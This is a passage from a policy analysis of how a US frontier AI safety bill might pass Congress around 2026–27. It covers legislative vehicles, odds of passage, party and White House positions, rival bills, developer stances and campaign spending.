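The Byrd rule would also exclude most of a frontier bill, because provisions such as a duty to report incidents within 72 hours barely affect federal spending. Fines would bring in some money, but senators could easily argue that the revenue was incidental to the safety policy. Congress could more plausibly use reconciliation to fund CAISI, the federal AI testing center. But reconciliation was unavailable in late 2026. The House adopted a budget resolution in July by 216–214, but the Senate had not adopted one by mid-November, according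 to Greenberg Traurig.

### Riding on the defence bill

Members can also attach a proposal to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. They most often use the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. Leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final text. If a proposed addition falls under another committee's jurisdiction, they normally ask that committee's leaders for permission, so its chair can often block the addition.

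The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2021. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it in March 2020 with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. The House added it to the defence bill that July. President Trump vetoed the defence bill in December for reasons unrelated to AI. The House voted 322–87 to override the veto, and the Senate followed by 81–13 on 1 January 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

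The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI work, supported research institutes and required the government's standards agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It imposed no new duties on AI companies and didn't displace any state law. The leaders of the responsible House committee agreed on the text, and the defence bill lost few votes, if any, by including it.

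Supporters of preemption tried the same route in late 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding limits on state AI laws to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Democrats, many state officials and some Republicans objected, and the leaders had given up by early December. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the limits as "attached" to the defence bill, but they never entered the final text. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, but an order cannot displace state law as a statute can.

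An addition endangers the larger bill if it loses more votes than it gains. The House passed this year's defence bill 216–212, so it would have failed on a tie if two supporters had switched sides. The final compromise usually gets more votes than that, partly because negotiators drop the most divisive provisions.

Much of the AI text in this year's bills concerns the military's own systems. The House version would create a Defense Department program to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee's version would have the department set up a common system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. It would also authorize a military command for robots and autonomous systems. Neither the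 incident program nor the new command would require a frontier developer to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor.

Three bills on chip exports got further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to include them in the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve their inclusion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of advanced AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Negotiators had not yet released the package, and both chambers still had to pass it.

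The chip bills succeeded after a similar bill had failed. In 2025, Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, and the White House persuaded negotiators to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, followed it with the AI OVERWATCH Act. By November 2026, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had increased support for export limits. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding the limits to the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

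The scandal helped, but the sponsors also had bill text ready for negotiators. In the same weeks, supporters of a federal floor had only Trahan's outline. Once negotiators release a defence compromise, changing it usually means reopening the deal with both chambers, so a frontier bill has almost certainly missed this year's package.

A government funding bill is another possible vehicle, because the current funding law expires after 11 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported talks on a temporary extension into late March and a dispute over military action against Iran, but didn't mention any frontier AI provision. A March deadline would give the new Democratic majorities a must-pass bill within three months of taking office, although they might not want to risk a government shutdown over AI audits.

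### Passing alone

A must-pass bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the proposals in it. In December 2024, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was part of a temporary funding bill that congressional leaders had negotiated. Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the whole package, and leaders replaced it with a shorter bill that left the act out.

The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had first introduced it in June 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January.

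The sponsors reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 16 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 28 days later. The House committee approved it 49–1, the full House passed it under suspension of the rules, and Trump signed it on 19 May. It became law about four months after its reintroduction and 11 months after it was first introduced.

The act shows that Congress can impose duties on technology companies. But it dealt with a harm that voters could easily understand, and teenage victims and their families told members about it directly. Several large platforms and the First Lady, Melania Trump, supported the act. Civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead websites to delete lawful material, but few members were willing to vote against a bill to protect the victims.

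The TAKE IT DOWN Act also left state laws on deepfakes in place, so members could support it without deciding whether California or Congress should regulate AI. Members considering a frontier bill cannot avoid that question. Dropping preemption of state laws from a frontier bill would make it more like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but would also remove the reason many Republicans and companies have for accepting federal duties.

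Frontier bills also lack an agreed text. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that lawmakers had yet to agree on preemption or on which core ideas should go into a final bill. Public concern about AI makes a vote more attractive to members, but they still have to decide details such as which agency should license auditors.

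### What ends on 3 January

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then dies. The deadline applies to H.R. 9925, to the AI bills the Science Committee approved over the summer, and to Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu wants to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The practical deadline comes sooner, because an unsigned bill dies if Congress has adjourned for good when the President's ten days to act run out. A bill would have to reach him by 22 December for those ten days to run out before the Congress ends. A later bill could still become law, but only with his signature, and Congress could not override him if he took no action.

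A bill reintroduced in January, when the new Congress begins, gets a new number and referral, and its sponsor must collect co-sponsors again. Earlier committee votes no longer count, so a bill that a committee approved 29–0 officially starts at the same point as one that no committee has considered. Signatures on discharge petitions also lapse, and the Senate must repeat any vote to advance the bill.

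The sponsors keep the text, the comments they received and any agreement they reached. Committees keep transcripts of past hearings, and staff who return still know the subject. Sponsors can use old cost estimates as a guide, but the Congressional Budget Office has to update them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act moved quickly in 2025 because senators had already settled the text. Less would carry over from H.R. 9925, since it apparently never had a hearing and its two authors disagree about a central clause.

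A new House can also let some bills skip committee. In January 2025, Republicans used the resolution adopting the House's rules to allow votes on 12 bills. One was the Laken Riley Act, on detaining immigrants accused of theft and other crimes, which had passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The House passed the new version on 7 January, and Trump signed the Senate's version on 29 January. Democrats could do the same for a frontier bill in January 2027 if they had a text ready. This would save months but skip the hearing and markup in which members could find drafting errors like those in the July bill.

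### What the odds are

Few bills of any kind become law. The figures below compare public laws with bills introduced. They slightly overstate the success rate of bills, because some laws begin as joint resolutions, which Congress numbers separately.

| Congress | Bills introduced | Public laws | Laws as a share of bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th, 2021–22 | About 15,000 | 362 | 2.4% |
| 118th, 2023–24 | About 16,000 | 274 | 1.7% |
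| 119th, to 2 September 2026 | More than 14,700 | 103 | 0.7% |

The last row combines bill and law numbers from Greenberg Traurig's account with the number of H.R. 9925. The figure in that row will rise because Congress passes many laws in its final weeks.

Most bills fail in committee. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found that roughly one in ten House bills from 1973 to 2008 got past committee, and about one in 25 became law.

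AI bills have done no better. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and only one passed. The count depends on what the researchers consider an AI bill. A single year is also too short to judge by, because sponsors can spend a whole two-year Congress on one proposal.

Counting bills also misses proposals that become law inside other bills. The original National AI Initiative Act, H.R. 6216, never passed the House under its own number, so it would count as a failure. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson call such proposals "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020). They found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, and that counting hitchhikers made lawmaking look more productive and less partisan. A proposal can therefore have a considerably better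 chance of becoming law than the bill that first contained it.

Volden and Wiseman also scored each member on how far the member's bills advanced, giving more weight to important bills. Committee chairs and members of the majority party scored much higher than others, and experience helped. In January, the majority-party advantage will pass from Obernolte to Trahan. Chairs may do well partly because other members bring them bills that already have support, and not only because they control the agenda.

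Support from the other party helps too. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023) that members who attract more co-sponsors from the other party get more of their bills through, whether or not their own party has the majority. Some of this may be because uncontroversial bills attract co-sponsors easily and would probably have done well without them.

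James Curry and Frances Lee reached a similar conclusion about parties in *The Limits of Party* (2020). They found that House and Senate majorities failed on about half of their priorities from 1985 to 2018, and that when they succeeded, they usually had substantial support from the minority party. This suggests that the Democrats' victory in November will not be enough to pass a frontier bill, even without a veto. But parties' priorities tend to be contested, so this finding may make agreement on less prominent subjects look harder than it is.

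The general rate is only a starting point for estimating a single bill's odds. Members introduce many bills to publicize a position or please a group of voters and make little effort to pass them, so a bill that two parties negotiated for months should start with better odds than average. A forecaster then has to adjust for what has happened to the bill since.

Suppose that 2 percent of bills become law, which is odds of 2 to 98. If bipartisan sponsors were three times as common among successful bills as among failed ones, a bipartisan bill's odds would be 6 to 98, or a chance of about 6 percent. If failed bills were also 20 times as likely as successful ones to reach the last month of a Congress without a hearing or markup, a bipartisan bill in that position would have odds of 6 to 1,960, or a chance of about 0.3 percent. The multipliers of three and 20 are invented, and the two facts are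 not independent, because bipartisan bills are more likely to get hearings. But the calculation shows how lost time can outweigh bipartisan support.

H.R. 9925 therefore has well under a 1 percent chance of becoming law by itself before 3 January. Its ideas have a slightly better chance, since leaders can still add a short provision to a year-end bill, but a full system of audits and preemption is unlikely to be added that way. A bill introduced in January would have two years, a majority-party sponsor and at least two more annual defence bills it could be attached to. Its chances would be several times higher than those of H.R. 9925 now, but probably still below 50 percent.

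## Reaching agreement between the parties, the chambers and the White House

A frontier AI bill introduced in January will need some Republican votes in the Senate. It will also need President Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. Its chances are hard to judge from party totals alone, because each party is divided over whether Congress should displace state AI laws.

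### Disagreements inside each party

Republicans who want one national rule include the president, Senator Ted Cruz and the current House leaders. They argue that differing state laws slow American companies. Two months after the Senate removed his moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Cruz called the idea "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Jay Obernolte also wants uniform rules but accepts far more federal regulation than most of this group; his July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

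Other Republicans defend state power. Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" in June. Byron Donalds, just elected governor of Florida, backed state AI rules even though an industry-funded committee had spent more than $2 million supporting him. Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025, but the bill she proposed in March 2026 also contains preemption, together with protections for children and artists. She seems to have objected mainly to how little the moratorium offered in return.

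A few Republicans are more concerned about the models themselves. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write AI bills.

Among Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam co-sponsored the July bill, which contained a preemption clause. Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a September conference that "we need to get Jay's legislation done". Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer had refused to negotiate from the June draft. Senator Ed Markey fought the 2025 moratorium.

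Lori Trahan has changed her position. In December, she warned in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that the ten-year moratorium would have erased the frontier laws of California and New York before they took effect. Her June draft would have replaced most of both laws with federal duties for three years.

The table sets out four positions on state law. The trades are inferences from what members have proposed or signed, and few have said publicly what they would give up.

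| Group | Examples | Wants | Might trade | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for one light national rule | Trump, Cruz, House leaders | An end to differing state AI laws | Child-safety rules and some transparency duties | A powerful new regulator |
| Republicans for state power | Roy, Donalds, Utah's Doug Fiefia | State control over harms such as deepfakes and fraud | For some, federal rules on disasters that cross state lines | A broad ban on state AI laws |
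| Democrats open to limited preemption | Peters, Subramanyam, Liccardo | Binding federal duties and outside audits | Some state authority over frontier safety | Preemption with no federal duties |
| Democrats against preemption | Markey, Foushee | Federal duties on top of state ones | Details such as deadlines and thresholds | Any loss of stricter state laws |

Dropping preemption would not unite the Democrats either. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, they also differ on licensing, liability and taxes, and their proposals range from federal safety standards to a charter for AI companies, like the one banks need. Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

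Voters are less divided over AI regulation than Congress is. An Annenberg survey cited by Tech Policy Press found that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the poll gives members little guidance on preemption, because a voter can want more regulation without caring whether it comes from a state or the federal government.

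### What the White House has asked for

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after preemption had failed twice in Congress. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever part of a $42.5 billion broadband program is not needed to build networks. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the order also called for a law setting a "minimally burdensome national standard".

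The order can pressure states even if no court rules for the administration. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any ruling, Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may have contributed, though legislators could also have had their own doubts about the old law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement treating laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

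On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for AI. It asked Congress to protect children, limit what data centers add to household energy bills, guard against unauthorized digital copies of people, and stop officials from pressing companies to alter AI-generated content. Under the framework, Congress would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but states could still enforce general laws, zone land for data centers and decide how their own agencies use AI.

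The framework also opposed any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI broadly, which could count against the July bill's new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Obernolte could reply that this official would work within an existing department and oversee only frontier developers, but a White House lawyer could just as easily call the office the regulator that the president had ruled out.

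House Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that Democrats might support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Obernolte and Trahan's draft instead offered Democrats audits of frontier models.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, the White House moved closer to frontier regulation by asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a classified process in which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency help decide how to test the models.

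Within two weeks, the administration imposed export controls after Anthropic refused a request to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had made the request after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing the models. The controls led Anthropic to withdraw both worldwide, because it could not identify foreign users in real time. Officials let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

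OpenAI had not planned to restrict access to its GPT-5.6 models, but it limited them to a small group of vetted organizations when the White House asked, without being ordered to. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who got access: "No law. No process."

In July, the administration considered an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The authority is a private body that supervises stockbrokers under government oversight, so the idea somewhat resembles the July bill's licensed verifiers. The authority's power over brokers comes from a federal statute. A similar body for AI could operate by agreement, but it would probably need an act of Congress to fine a company that refused to join.

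The administration chose a voluntary accord instead. Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, signed it on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety but allows for later regulation, the Associated Press reported.

These steps suggest that the White House now accepts government testing and outside audits, both central to the July bill. It still resists letting Congress make them compulsory. It has also been willing to restrict particular models itself, so its objection is not simply to government power over AI companies.

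### Whether voluntary measures help or hinder a statute

A voluntary accord gives a reluctant senator a reason to wait. If the largest developers have already agreed to hire auditors, the senator can say that Congress should see how the audits go before adding fines. Companies can make the same argument, and they can leave the accord if it becomes expensive.

But an accord can also make a statute easier to pass. A company that already pays for an audit loses less from a law requiring one, and may want the law to bind competitors that don't pay for audits. Auditors also gain experience that Congress can draw on. If a signatory ignores its auditor and something goes wrong, supporters of a statute can point to the failure.

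There is little evidence so far that voluntary agreements prevent legislation. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and Congress passed no frontier AI statute in the next three years, but that does not show that the commitments were the reason. The July bill did not advance after the September 2026 accord, but Congress was away campaigning for much of October, and the sponsors then fell out over Trahan's changes.

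The export controls seem to have increased the demand for legislation more than the accord reduced it. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary for the legal basis of the controls. Companies that face unpredictable orders also have a stronger reason to accept predictable rules, even strict ones. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly".

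The accord probably does more to reassure members who were already doubtful about regulation than to increase enthusiasm among people who wanted a law anyway. Since a bill needs several Republican senators, that reassurance could matter more.

### Rival bills

Members have proposed several other ways to regulate advanced AI, and some of them conflict with the July bill.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | State law |
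|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Displaces new state duties on three subjects |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Developers must join a federal testing program before deployment | No preemption clause |
| SANDBOX Act (Cruz) | Companies can apply for waivers from federal rules | No preemption clause |
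| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn) | Protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech | Includes preemption |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Testing framework before deployment; voluntary incident reports | No preemption in published summaries |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down a system | No preemption in published summaries |
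| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developers are liable when an AI system does harm that would be unlawful if a person did it | Leaves state law in force |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up the testing program in the Energy Department and fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part. This is stricter than the July bill, which would let a developer release a model before any outside body has judged its safeguards. Hawley's sponsorship shows that a Republican can support strong federal duties without asking for preemption.

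Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same month, takes the opposite approach: it would let a company ask for a renewable two-year waiver of a federal rule that held back its AI product. The act would not affect state laws, which Cruz has tried to block separately. Few federal AI rules apply to most frontier developers, so the act would offer them little unless Congress first passed something like the July bill.

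Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have frontier models tested before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary. The July bill makes reporting compulsory and focuses on a developer's plans and safeguards. A compromise could combine the two and add the Lieu-Moran duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism, which does not specify how a developer should test its models. Agreeing on which department is in charge would be harder, since the Hawley-Blumenthal program would add the Energy Department to the overlap between Commerce and Homeland Security.

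Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles for a bill, including enforceable safety standards from the federal standards agency, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. According to National Law Review, Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

The FRONTIER Act apparently has no Senate companion, a matching bill that a senator introduces so that both chambers can work on the same text. Neither the announcement from Obernolte's office nor Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) named a senator. Sponsors usually publicize a companion because it shows that a bill has a chance in the other chamber, so the omission is fairly good evidence that there isn't one. The Senate can take up a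 House bill without a companion, but no senator has had to defend this text or count votes for it, and Cantwell's committee could easily start from her principles instead.

### What the developers want

Among leading developers, Anthropic has asked for the strongest federal powers. In response to the June executive order, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself) and a government power to block high-risk releases. His proposal goes further than the July bill in one respect, by letting governments act on a test result before a danger becomes imminent.

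On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Supporters of Obernolte's version can cite this as support for one standard, and supporters of Trahan's as support for binding duties. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI would still back a federal law that let New York and Illinois require more.

Frontier bills raise another difficulty for companies that publish their models' weights or depend on others doing so. A developer can obey an order to suspend a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published. Any serious emergency power therefore puts more pressure on the decision to release weights. In July, more than 20 of these companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed an open letter urging the administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which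 anyone can download and run. Amodei opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Employees have sometimes taken stronger positions than their companies. In late July, more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms signed a letter saying that government and industry may need a way to "buy time" for safety work.

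These public positions don't show what the companies tell congressional staff privately. Developers that agree on mandatory audits may still disagree about the thresholds, and each stands to gain from duties that are harder for its competitors to meet.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political committees, Public First and Leading the Future, together spent more than $117 million on the 2026 elections. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its main donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

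| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Won their seats | 10 | 41 |
| In the Alex Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. One was in Mississippi, where the group's candidate, Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, later lost.

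Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its best-known victory came in June, when Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First outspent Leading the Future in that race by almost two to one, so Leading the Future's money can't have decided the result by itself. After the defeat, more safety advocates became politically active.

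Brockman then withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and in October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the industry network had named, distanced himself from it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI committees were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future still spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million in the same race.

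Several winners will probably work on AI bills. Public First backed Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major AI laws in their states and are now entering the House. It also backed Foushee and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advertised against Trahan in June. His dual role doesn't mean that Anthropic chose the advertisements, and the company's framework asked for a federal law. But a member who hears from Carson's advocacy group may also be thinking about his election committee, just as members who hear from the technology companies' trade groups have reason to think about Leading the Future.

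Money may be most useful for stopping a bill. A group that wants a law has to persuade both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to succeed with only one of them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, noted after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His advice to build a broad coalition is sensible, but the 60-vote threshold also makes it easier for his side to block a bill.

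### Who controls Congress from January

Democrats won both chambers. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three still unassigned. That is their most since the 1992 election, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). They gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority, their largest in 16 years according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. Trump remains president until January 2029.

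Crowell & Moring noted that 56 percent of voters in exit polls called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Trahan reads the results as a demand for rules on AI and points to more than 40 local measures on data centers in ten states, where voters nearly always favoured limits. Those measures are weak evidence of support for a frontier bill, because someone who votes against a data center may be thinking of electricity prices or noise and have no opinion on who should audit a model. The election was also about living costs and an unpopular war in Iran.

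House Democrats could lose 41 of their members' votes and still pass a bill without any Republicans. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto, assuming everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

Trump has promised to use the veto, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority*. Republican senators who defy him also take a personal risk, as John Cornyn of Texas did when he lost his primary this year after a feud with the president. But the candidate who beat Cornyn then lost the seat to a Democrat, so other Republicans could reasonably conclude instead that staying close to Trump is risky.

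The new majority can investigate AI developers without the president's support. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and from January they can issue subpoenas. A committee can therefore learn a good deal about an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion without a new statute, but it can't fine a developer for weak security or order a developer to suspend a model.

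Democrats also have to choose among their own proposals. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers. Having many bills gives members more ideas to combine but also divides their support. The Senate has not decided whether to create a new committee for AI.

### How the bargain changes

Before the election, Democrats had to worry that Republicans would preempt state laws and give nothing in return. A Democrat who thought the next attempt might succeed could see temporary preemption with strong audits as a good deal. From January, Democrats can keep preemption out of any bill they control, and if Congress passes nothing, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force. Democrats now have less reason to accept preemption and can ask for stricter duties in return.

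Trahan wrote in December that the July bill's requirements had once seemed the best Democrats could hope for and were now "table stakes". Her updated version would place independent evaluators permanently inside the largest laboratories and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government order a particular fix or pause a model when a developer had not dealt adequately with a catastrophic risk. The July bill, by contrast, lets a developer reject a verifier's advice unless the danger becomes an emergency.

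A federal floor would probably unite more House Democrats than the July clause did. But companies would have to follow state rules as well as accept audits, whereas the July bill offered them protection from new state rules on the same subjects in exchange for the audits. Anthropic might still support a floor because it has its own reasons for wanting mandatory testing. Trade groups that supported the June draft for its single standard would have much less reason to support a floor, and they could take their objections to the Senate.

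Some Republicans might in principle prefer a floor to a ceiling, because it leaves more power with the states. Hawley has already sponsored a bill that would require strict federal testing without preempting state law. But a conservative who dislikes preemption may dislike a new federal regulator just as much, and Roy's objection to the June draft doesn't make him likely to vote for Trahan's version. The four Republican votes in the Senate are possible, but nobody has named the senators who would cast them.

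Trump's signature looks the hardest to get. His order asked for one national standard, and his Justice Department is challenging state AI laws in court. If he signed a bill that set only minimum standards, he would confirm the states' right to pass stricter laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the veto as a chance for light regulation that deals with the main concerns. Democrats may decide that a law light enough for Trump to sign is worse than the existing state laws.

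The permitting law that passed in December shows that a bill can win votes from both parties, but most of its support came from the president's own. In the House, 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and an independent voted for it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026), and Trump had already praised it. A frontier AI bill in 2027 would need the reverse coalition, with most of its votes coming from Democrats.

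Negotiators could try a ceiling on state rules that begins only when the federal duties take effect and ends after three years unless Congress renews it. Democrats would get the stronger audits, companies would get a period with one set of frontier rules, and neither side would have to concede permanently on state power. Many Democrats would still refuse, especially those who opposed the June draft over its three-year limit. They might be more willing if states kept their existing laws and only gave up the power to add new ones during that period.

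A smaller concession could reduce duplicate paperwork for companies without removing any state's safety rules. California's SB 53 already allows the state to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Congress could encourage other states to do the same, so that a developer files one report by the strictest deadline. This would work well with a federal floor, but it would probably not satisfy a president who wants state AI laws gone.

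Democrats could also offer to include parts of Trump's March framework. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Associated Press that aligning with the framework might help them, though they would struggle to convince constituents that the result met all their concerns. Rules on children's safety or electricity costs could attract votes from both parties, but adding them would bring back the disadvantages of the 269-page draft.

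An article in National Law Review says bills on children's safety and chip exports are the most likely to pass, and that a comprehensive AI law may have to wait for a major incident. Even an incident might not be enough, since the frontier bill had not had a hearing by the end of November despite the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is more hopeful, and told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential" for the next Congress.

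Her second reason seems stronger, because every new state law makes a national standard more valuable to companies. If ten more states passed frontier laws in 2027, developers might accept audits and corrective orders they would resist today, in exchange for even a temporary ceiling. They could then press Republicans and the White House to take the deal. But the same state laws would make Democrats less willing to offer it.

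The presidential campaign will give both parties another reason to wait. Democrats who expect to win the White House in 2028 could hold out for a president who would sign a bill that sets a floor, and Republicans could hope to win back a chamber. Trahan argues against waiting because the risks will continue through the election and the next president will inherit whatever Congress has put in place by then. A Democrat who agrees with her may have to accept a weaker bill in 2027 than the party could pass in 2029.
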